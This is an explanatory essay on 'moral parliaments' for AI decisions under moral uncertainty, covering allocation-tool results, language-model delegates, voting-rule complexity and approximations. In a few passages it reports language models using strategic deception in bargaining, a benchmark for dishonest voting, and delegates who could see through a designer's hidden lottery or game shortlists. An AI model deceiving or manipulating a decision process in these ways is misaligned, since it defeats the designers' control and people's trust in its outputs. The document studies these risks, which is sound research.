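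The tool's results for a parliament modelled on effective altruists depended heavily on which rule the parliament used. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues found that the results for a COVID-19 budget also depended heavily on the rule. They gave equal representation to six worldviews, including a utilitarian one, a libertarian one and one that prioritizes people in immediate danger. The money could go to air filters in schools, mask enforcement, antiviral drugs, research on a better vaccine or outreach for existing vaccines.

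| Rule | Recommended use of the money |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | no answer, because all six are tied |
| Weighted sum | all to vaccine research |
| Maximin (best for the least satisfied worldview) | nearly even split |
| Approval | vaccine research and outreach only |
| Borda | all to vaccine outreach |
| Ranked choice | all to vaccine outreach |
| Marketplace (each worldview spends its share) | spread over everything except masks |
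| Nash bargaining from those shares | spread over everything except masks |

Only half the delegates approved of the allocation that won the approval vote.

These results assume that every dollar given to a project does as much good as the one before. When Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* assumed diminishing returns, the weighted sum gave vaccine projects only a slight majority of the money instead of all of it, and maximin shifted towards antivirals. This factual assumption about spending mattered about as much as the choice of rule. Factual assumptions also mattered in Rethink Priorities' original tool, where a tenfold increase in a project's estimated effect on existential risk made it a top choice under the weighted sum and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting.

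How a designer writes down a worldview can matter just as much. In a version about global health charities, Rethink Priorities included one worldview with the moral weights of the charity evaluator GiveWell and another that values extra income ten times as highly. Under GiveWell's weights, MiracleFeet, which corrects club foot in children, scores 1,299 points, and Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families, scores 826. Under the income-focused worldview, they score 3,633 and 8,183. With a weighted sum and no diminishing returns, Heifer overtakes MiracleFeet once the income-focused worldview has more than about 9% of the seats. But the designer could have expressed the same worldview by keeping the original weight on income and dividing all the others by ten. Its scores would then be a tenth as large, and it would need about 51% of the seats for Heifer to overtake MiracleFeet.

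The tool treats moral considerations as amounts to add up, so it has trouble with absolute prohibitions, as Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge. Rethink Priorities reports that its researchers spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree, although little was at stake. A group can use the tool to see that it has to choose a rule as well as a set of credences. The tool is little help in predicting how delegates would behave, because it represents them as lists of numbers and applies a formula to them.

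### Do language models make faithful delegates?

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* was an early attempt to combine language models based on different ethical theories, using a weighted sum. More recent work has tested whether a model can follow a given theory, since a delegate is useful only if it represents its theory accurately.

In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning clearly shifted models' decisions towards utilitarianism or deontology but brought no improvement for virtue ethics, probably because the original model already leaned that way and had little to gain. If such a model played all the delegates in a moral parliament, the utilitarian and the deontologist might keep some of that leaning, which would give virtue ethics more influence than its share of seats warrants.

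Models also differ in how they apply the same moral theory. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models judge 42,501 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. Each model scored how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, under five approaches: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. A statistical method then estimated how reliable each model was and combined the scores into one verdict per approach. With five models, individual models' agreement with the combined verdicts ranged from 72 to 90 out of 100 for justice, but from 39 to 80 for deontology. In a moral parliament, a deontologist played by one model could therefore vote quite differently from one played by another.

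The method combines models rather than moral theories, so it doesn't resolve conflicts between deontology and utilitarianism. A designer could use it to fill a single seat, by asking several models what deontology recommends and combining their answers. It is also less affected by bad data than a plain average. When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, the average followed the fake model more closely than it followed any real one, because the real models mostly gave scores near the middle. The fake model had little effect on the statistical method's results.

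Yuan and colleagues also adjusted how the weakest model, Llama 2 13B, represents the words for the two theories it handled worst. In a group of four models, its match with the consensus rose from 38 to 59 on deontology and from 42 to 50 on utilitarianism. But when all four models came from the Llama family, their consensus was weak, and the same adjustment made the worst model slightly worse. The method has no independent standard of correctness, so if one model understood deontology better than the others, the method would identify it as the one to correct.

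Using a different model for each theory also adds disagreement that comes from the models rather than the theories. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) put 1,000 forum dilemmas to pairs of models without assigning them theories. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed at once on 66% of them, and each agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 53%. Using one model for every seat removes this source of disagreement, but then all the delegates share that model's misunderstandings.

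### What discussion does to the vote

ADEPT, described in *Simulating Ethics* (2025), is the closest thing to a working parliament of language models. It has a panel of six personas, each with an ethical outlook or the perspective of a group with a stake in the decision. In an example explained by the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a panel decides how to divide scarce ventilators. The personas make opening statements, rebut each other and vote by secret ballot on policies such as ranking patients by prognosis or giving essential workers extra points. People can read and edit the text files that define each persona.

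ADEPT ran the debate twice. In the second run, a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist. Both panels reached the same conclusion, but by different arguments and with different coalitions. All four personas who sat on both panels reached different final positions in the two runs.

In Bostrom's parliament, a delegate might change her vote as part of a deal. ADEPT's three rounds do not include bargaining, so the personas apparently changed their votes in response to arguments. That is sensible for an ethics committee, but a delegate with a fixed theory should vote for the policy her theory ranks highest, regardless of who the other delegates are. Each panel debated only once, so some of the changes may also have been due to chance.

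Discussion often changes the outcome in other systems too. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026), models with different teaching roles voted on how to respond to a student. In 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the voting rule, the winner changed after the models criticised and revised each other's proposals. Discussion may also favour one theory. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models are more utilitarian in groups than alone, and warns that aligning each model separately will not guarantee that a group of them behaves well. In a moral parliament, a shift like this would give utilitarianism more influence than its credence justifies, even if every theory had the right number of seats.

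Whoever words the motions may have even more power than whoever sets the order of the ballots. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice between individual and group interests, in two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose group interests 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under the other. They were not representing moral theories, however, and a delegate with precise scores for each option might be less affected by wording.

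### Conditions that nobody has tested

No experiment has followed a moral parliament through a long series of connected choices, where circular preferences and bad early deals cause harm. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents faced at most two dilemmas per episode, and the language models usually discussed one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a system that plans whole courses of action and can handle absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on stealing insulin even when stealing would do the most good. But in that system a higher-ranked theory always takes precedence over a lower one, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

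The delegates have also not been skilled strategists. Ecoffet and Lehman's networks learned simple tactics, Rethink Priorities' delegates have none, and ADEPT's personas only argue. Ali's negotiating models often missed deals that would have benefited everyone, and they represented groups of people rather than moral theories. *AgentCity* (2026) points out that strategy was also missing from a 2024 test in which head-to-head voting rules outperformed plurality, since all the agents voted sincerely.

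Some evidence suggests that we can't assume delegates will be sincere. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among language models that bargained over simulated sales. A delegate with a private estimate of how much her theory had at stake would be in a similar position to a used-car seller. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) presents a benchmark for dishonest voting. For each election, a program computes the result of every ballot the model could cast, which shows whether the model missed a chance to gain by lying, tried to and miscalculated, or found the best lie. The benchmark covers one voter in one election, so it leaves out deals, threats and control of the agenda.

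These votes were all on hypothetical cases, involving trolleys, ventilators and COVID-19 projects, so nothing real has depended on them. Many of the models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. A stronger model might represent Kantianism more faithfully, but it would also be better at working out which lies would help the Kantian side.

Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. A researcher could give current models the 40, 35 and 25 seats of the earlier example and let them vote on which theories a successor should include. This would show whether the delegates exclude one another as readily as the MIRIx workshop participants feared. It would also show whether a promise not to do so holds once one party can gain by breaking it.

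## Could a superintelligence compute the parliament's decision?

The systems built so far chose among a few dozen options at most, and a laptop can count votes on those instantly. A superintelligence planning the use of whole galaxies would have much more to compute. For each decision, it would have to score the options under each moral theory, work out what the delegates would agree to, and find the winner under the voting rule. Faster computers help a lot with finding the winner but much less with scoring, because someone must first settle what a theory implies for options that nobody has considered.

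### Too many packages

Delegates who trade have to consider several issues together, and the number of possible combinations of outcomes grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no issues give 1,024 combinations, and 100 give about 1.3 × 10^30. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* proposed describing each delegate by a ranking of all the combinations. A computer that examined a billion billion combinations per second would need about 40,000 years to go through those for 100 issues once.

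A theory with a simple structure doesn't need such a list. If a package's score is the sum of its scores on the separate issues, 100 numbers describe the theory, and the parliament can use the weighted sum to decide each issue separately. If pairs of issues also affect each other, like the bills about whether cows are people and whether to eat people, describing the theory takes up to 4,950 more numbers. The description is still short, but the best package is now hard to find, because changing the decision on one issue can change the best decision on others. An AI with only one moral theory would have the same difficulty.

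Strict requirements cause a similar problem. Suppose the theories impose thousands of conditions such as "leave this planet alone, or ask its inhabitants first, or build no digital minds there". The AI can easily check a given package against every condition, but finding one that meets them all, or showing that none exists, may take far longer. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, the standard example of a problem in NP.

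Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* defines NP as the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Researchers generally believe that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it by 3 December 2026. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is finding the best package when pairs of issues interact.

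### Finding the winner from a list

Suppose someone has cut the options down to a manageable list. Plurality voting then only requires the computer to count first choices, and proportional chances voting also requires it to draw a random number. The Borda rule takes slightly more work, but with 100 delegates and 1,000 options it needs about 100,000 additions, which is still trivial.

Some rules that elect the head-to-head winner whenever there is one need much more computation when there isn't. Young's rule picks the option that needs the fewest voters removed to become the head-to-head winner. Dodgson's rule, which Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) devised in 1876, picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options in the voters' rankings to become the head-to-head winner. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings and elects the option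 at the top.

For example, suppose 40 utilitarians rank three plans in the order A, B, C; 35 Kantians rank them B, C, A; and 25 virtue ethicists rank them C, A, B. The lowest number in each row wins.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young (delegates to remove) | 21 | 31 | 51 |
| Dodgson (swaps) | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| Kemeny (disagreements in the best ranking with this plan on top) | 120 | 130 | 150 |

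All three rules choose A, and anyone can check this by hand. With 20 plans, Kemeny's rule chooses among 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings, although a well-known shortcut reduces the work to about a million partial rankings.

When the numbers of voters and options can both grow without limit, finding these winners appears to be harder than solving 3-SAT. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* reports that all three problems are complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, which means they are among the hardest problems in it. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* describes this class as the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could ask an oracle a batch of NP questions all at once. Even confirming a winner seems slow, because it requires showing that no other option could win with fewer changes. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election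 Systems* concludes that the three rules are unlikely to be useful in practice.

A moral parliament may have 100 delegates but only a few different ballots, which can make its decision easier to compute. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (2016) proves that for any fixed number of weighted voters, a computer can find the Dodgson and Young winners in polynomial time. Finding the best ranking under Kemeny's rule, however, is NP-hard even with four voters. For a parliament of three or four theories, the main obstacle is usually the number of options to rank rather than counting the votes.

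### Predicting the deal

The Nash bargaining solution is easy to compute when the options form a convex set, which is one that contains every mixture of its members. The ways of dividing a budget are an example, because the average of any two divisions is also a division. Taking logarithms turns the Nash formula into

*p*₁ log(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + *p*₂ log(*u*₂ − *d*₂) + …

If each extra pound does no more good than the one before, a division that can't be improved by small changes is the one that maximises this sum, so a program can find it by repeatedly making small improvements. The program also needs a compact description of the options, such as one share for each of 100 projects.

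Yes-or-no issues fit this picture if the delegates accept lotteries and each delegate's score for a plan is the sum of its scores on the separate issues. A plan is then a list of 100 probabilities, one for each issue. If the issues interact, the lottery must be over packages, which are combinations of yes-or-no answers to all the issues. The best lottery never needs more packages than there are theories, but the AI must still find those few among about 10^30 possible packages.

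Ruling out lotteries makes the problem hard even without interactions. Suppose two theories with equal credence must divide 100 indivisible galaxies, agree on how much each galaxy is worth, and get nothing without a deal. The product of their gains is largest when their shares are equal in value, and deciding whether an exactly equal split exists is NP-hard. But the AI doesn't need an exact answer, because a split of 50.1% to 49.9% has a product only 0.0004% below that of an equal split.

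Delegates who choose their own moves are much harder to predict. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. This differs from the Nash bargaining solution. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that Nash proved every finite game has an equilibrium, but his theorem gives no efficient way to find one.

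Finding an exact equilibrium between two players is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. The standard problem in PPAD is like looking for the end of a path in a maze of one-way passages, where each junction has at most one way in and one way out. A path that starts at a junction with no way in must end somewhere, but it may pass through an astronomical number of junctions first. With three players, the problem is complete for FIXP, a class that involves finding points left unchanged by a function built from ordinary arithmetic. The exact probabilities may then be irrational, so they can't be written as fractions.

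Accepting a near-equilibrium is of limited help. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures nearness by how much any player could still gain by switching strategy, with payoffs from 0 to 1. The best polynomial-time methods guarantee that this gain is at most about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. A delegate who could gain almost a third of the full range of payoffs would surely switch, so such a result is a poor guide to what she would do. The paper proves that, if a conjecture about PPAD is true, then for any guarantee below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time method can achieve it.

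These running times also assume a table that lists every combination of strategies, and bargaining makes such tables huge. A delegate who answers yes or no to five offers in turn, and can base each answer on the other side's earlier answers, has 31 situations to plan for and more than two billion possible plans.

Finding an equilibrium might not settle the outcome either. In the vote-splitting example, five parties would unite against option X in an open plurality vote, but they could unite behind any of their five favourites. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, and no amount of computing power determines which one the parties would choose.

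### What hardness does not rule out

An NP-hard problem has no known method that is fast in every case, but the cases a parliament faces might be easy. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that P could differ from NP while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. P could also equal NP because of an algorithm too slow to use.

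In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero. Anthropic published its own proof, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a simpler one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the discovery would not speed up a real parliament's decisions.

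The algorithm also doesn't extend to every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the example of Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Splitting galaxies equally is a case of this problem. The best methods for Subset Sum still take roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. For 100 galaxies that is about 10^15 steps, which would take a thousandth of a second at a billion billion steps per second.

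NP-hardness does not depend on the refuted hypothesis, so the results about voting rules still stand. Deng and colleagues' result rests on a related conjecture, which they say the refutation does not directly contradict. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. According to Quanta Magazine, it is unknown whether their proof has any implications for P versus NP.

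Raw speed helps little because each additional yes-or-no issue doubles the number of packages. A computer a billion times faster can search the packages for only 30 more issues in the same time. If an AI used all of the roughly 10^120 operations available in the smaller universe of Wei Dai's example to check packages, it could cover 398 issues. A superintelligence would have to rely on better methods and on the structure of its problems, and it might be very good at using both. If P equalled NP and someone found a fast enough algorithm, a superintelligence could quickly find Kemeny winners and two-player equilibria, but it would still need the scores.

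### Turning a moral theory into scores

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* uses trolley problems on a grid, which are simple enough that Ecoffet and Lehman could write each theory's scores in a small table. They call specifying these scores for complex simulations or the real world a substantial challenge, because a program would have to recognise things like bodily harm, the emotions of people and animals, and violations of laws or social norms.

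Applying different theories also requires different facts. In an example from *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin has an expected score of −5. Waiting has an expected score of −8.4, because Hal has a 16% chance of surviving that long. The utilitarian evaluation depends only on the deaths and their probabilities, while a deontological one also depends on who owns the insulin.

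Having several theories also makes planning harder. An AI with a single score can discard every plan except the best, but an AI that can't yet weigh its theories against each other can discard a plan only if another plan is better according to at least one theory and no worse according to the others. If two theories have exactly opposite preferences on ten yes-or-no issues, the AI may have to keep all 1,024 combinations of decisions.

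A superintelligence might propose actions less familiar than those involving insulin or trolleys, such as merging two people's minds or running a thousand copies of one person for an hour. Human writing gives little guidance on whether deleting one of those copies would count as killing on a Kantian view. A trained evaluator would still produce a score. The Kantian delegates would use that score to bargain, and counting votes faster would not make it more accurate.

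Moral theories differ even in what they evaluate. A utilitarian compares whole futures, while a deontologist judges particular acts, so she may accept or reject the same future depending on how it comes about. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion described a deontologist who refuses to lie even when one lie would save her from telling ten later. A score that adds up a finite penalty for each lie cannot represent her view.

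Another participant suggested that delegates vote on complete courses of action, with the deontologist scoring acceptable ones 1 and all others 0. That might work for a person's plans over a few years. But every course open to a superintelligence might include a violation. The deontologist would then score a plan with one lie the same as a plan with a million, and would have no reason to bargain for fewer.

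A third participant asked whether some delegates could represent a person's intuitions even if that person can't say in advance how those delegates would vote, and whether a delegate could rank some bills but not others. A superintelligence might predict the person's reactions well. But there may be nothing to predict where a ranking has gaps, so whoever builds the evaluator would have to fill them in or let the delegate abstain.

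### Delegates who see through the lottery

Even with good scores, a designer has to decide how capable the delegates should be. The hidden plurality count works only if the delegates falsely believe that a lottery will decide the outcome. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would notice the deception, at least over time, but say that one can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. This makes sense if the AI only predicts what someone with the false belief would do. It is harder to arrange if the AI runs the delegates as reasoning programs.

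Suppose a delegate starts out 99% sure that there is a lottery, and in each of the next ten votes an option with 60% of the votes wins. A real lottery would produce this run only 0.6% of the time, whereas a plurality count always would. She should now be about 63% sure that there is no lottery, and after 20 such votes more than 99% sure. Erasing her memory between votes would hide the pattern. But if she runs on a language model, she may have read about the trick, which Bostrom published in 2009. She might also doubt that any sensible designer would let a lottery decide the future of the universe.

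Delegates who worked this out would bargain as they do under an open plurality vote. The result could be even less fair if only the larger party did so, because the smaller party might reject modest offers while it still believed it had a chance in the lottery. The larger party would gain because its delegates were more suspicious, even if its theory had become no more credible.

Less capable delegates would be easier to fool, but they would also miss good compromises, as the language models in Ali's experiments often did. A designer could avoid the deception by using the Nash formula, which involves no vote. A designer could also remove every catastrophic option first and then hold a real lottery, so that the delegates' belief is true and an unlucky draw does limited harm.

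### Rules in place of delegates

Capable delegates might also find strategies that nobody foresaw, so a commenter in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion wanted them to follow a fixed algorithm. The commenter also suggested replacing the parliament with a single algorithm that resembled it only in spirit.

The comparison was with the stable marriage problem, the problem of pairing *n* men with *n* women so that no man and woman both prefer each other to their partners. A simple procedure of proposals and refusals solves this in at most *n*² proposals, without simulating the courtships.

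The commenter suggested that such an algorithm might, for example, minimise the delegates' total regret. In the earlier parliament with 70 and 30 delegates, option A is worth 10 to the larger party and 1 to the smaller, B is worth 1 to the larger and 10 to the smaller, and a compromise is worth 6 to each. If a delegate's regret is how far the chosen option falls short of her favourite, the total is 270 for A, 630 for B and 400 for the compromise, so A wins.

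Minimising the delegates' total regret always agrees with maximising the weighted sum of the same scores, because each delegate's best score is fixed, so it needs the same intertheoretic comparisons. Minimising the largest regret of any single delegate would select the compromise, but it would protect a theory with one delegate as much as a theory with 99. The underlying difficulty, as the commenter saw, is that anyone who could write down the right quantity to optimise would already have solved the problem.

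A parliament replaced by a fixed algorithm would be little more than a list of scores and weights. This would remove threats, deception and unforeseen tactics, but also the delegates' ability to think of new compromises. A designer could keep some of this ability by giving each theory a capable program that searches for promising packages, then using a fixed rule to choose among them.

These programs could still try to influence the result through what they put on the list. The Nash bargaining solution offers some protection if the disagreement point comes from outside the negotiation. Adding a package then changes the result only if the new package becomes part of the solution. Under the Borda rule, by contrast, a program could help one package by adding others that lose.

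### Approximate parliaments

A superintelligence would often have to approximate the parliament's decision, and its shortcuts could shift power between theories. For example, it could divide 100 issues equally among ten committees, with every theory keeping its usual share of delegates on each. Each committee would consider 1,024 packages, for a total of 10,240. But if life on Earth and the distant galaxies went to different committees, the utilitarians and the common-sense party could not make the swap described earlier, and both would be worse off.

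The committees could instead send three packages each to the full parliament, which would have 59,049 combinations to compare. The shortlists would have to include packages that are good for one party and bad for another. If every committee sent only its best compromises, a party could not trade a loss on one committee's issues for a win on another's.

Sampling could help when there are too many theories to represent individually. A hundred yes-or-no questions about ethics would distinguish about 10^30 theories, so the AI might draw 100 delegates at random according to its credences. A theory with 1% credence would then have a 37% chance of getting no delegates, and a family of theories with 55% credence would have an 18% chance of falling short of a majority. Fixing each broad family's number of seats and drawing only the variants within it would be safer.

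Having one language model imagine the whole negotiation takes much less computation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, simulate a negotiation between rational parties who seek mutual benefit, and treat their conclusion as the moral answer. The parties are people rather than moral theories, though a designer could adapt the prompt. Users could then mistake the model's own moral leanings for a compromise between the theories.

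For routine choices, the parliament could adopt general policies and meet again only for exceptions. It could not work out a complete policy, because even ten yes-or-no facts distinguish 1,024 situations, and two possible actions in each give about 10^308 policies to compare. If the AI made a billion decisions a day and one in a million were exceptional, the parliament would need to meet only 1,000 times a day. A test for exceptions based on stakes averaged across theories would miss cases that only a theory with few delegates considers grave, such as a breach of an absolute prohibition. To catch these cases, each theory could have its own power to call a meeting, with a limit on how often its delegates may use it.

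Errors in the scores would affect some theories more than others. Estimating the welfare in a galaxy requires a long forecast, while checking whether a plan involves lying may require much less forecasting. Suppose the utilitarian scores contain random errors as large as the real differences between options. Variance normalisation divides the scores by a spread that includes these errors, so the real differences shrink to about 71% of their proper size and the utilitarians' actual preferences lose influence.

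Without normalisation, the same errors can give utilitarian scores too much influence. If 1,000 plans are equally good for utilitarians, the highest score will on average exceed the plan's true value by about 3.2 times the typical error. The AI might then choose that plan over one the Kantians prefer, for a benefit that doesn't exist. To detect such biases, the AI could repeat a random sample of its decisions with far more computing power. If the new decisions nearly always favoured the same theory more than the originals did, the designers would know that the shortcuts had disadvantaged that theory's delegates.
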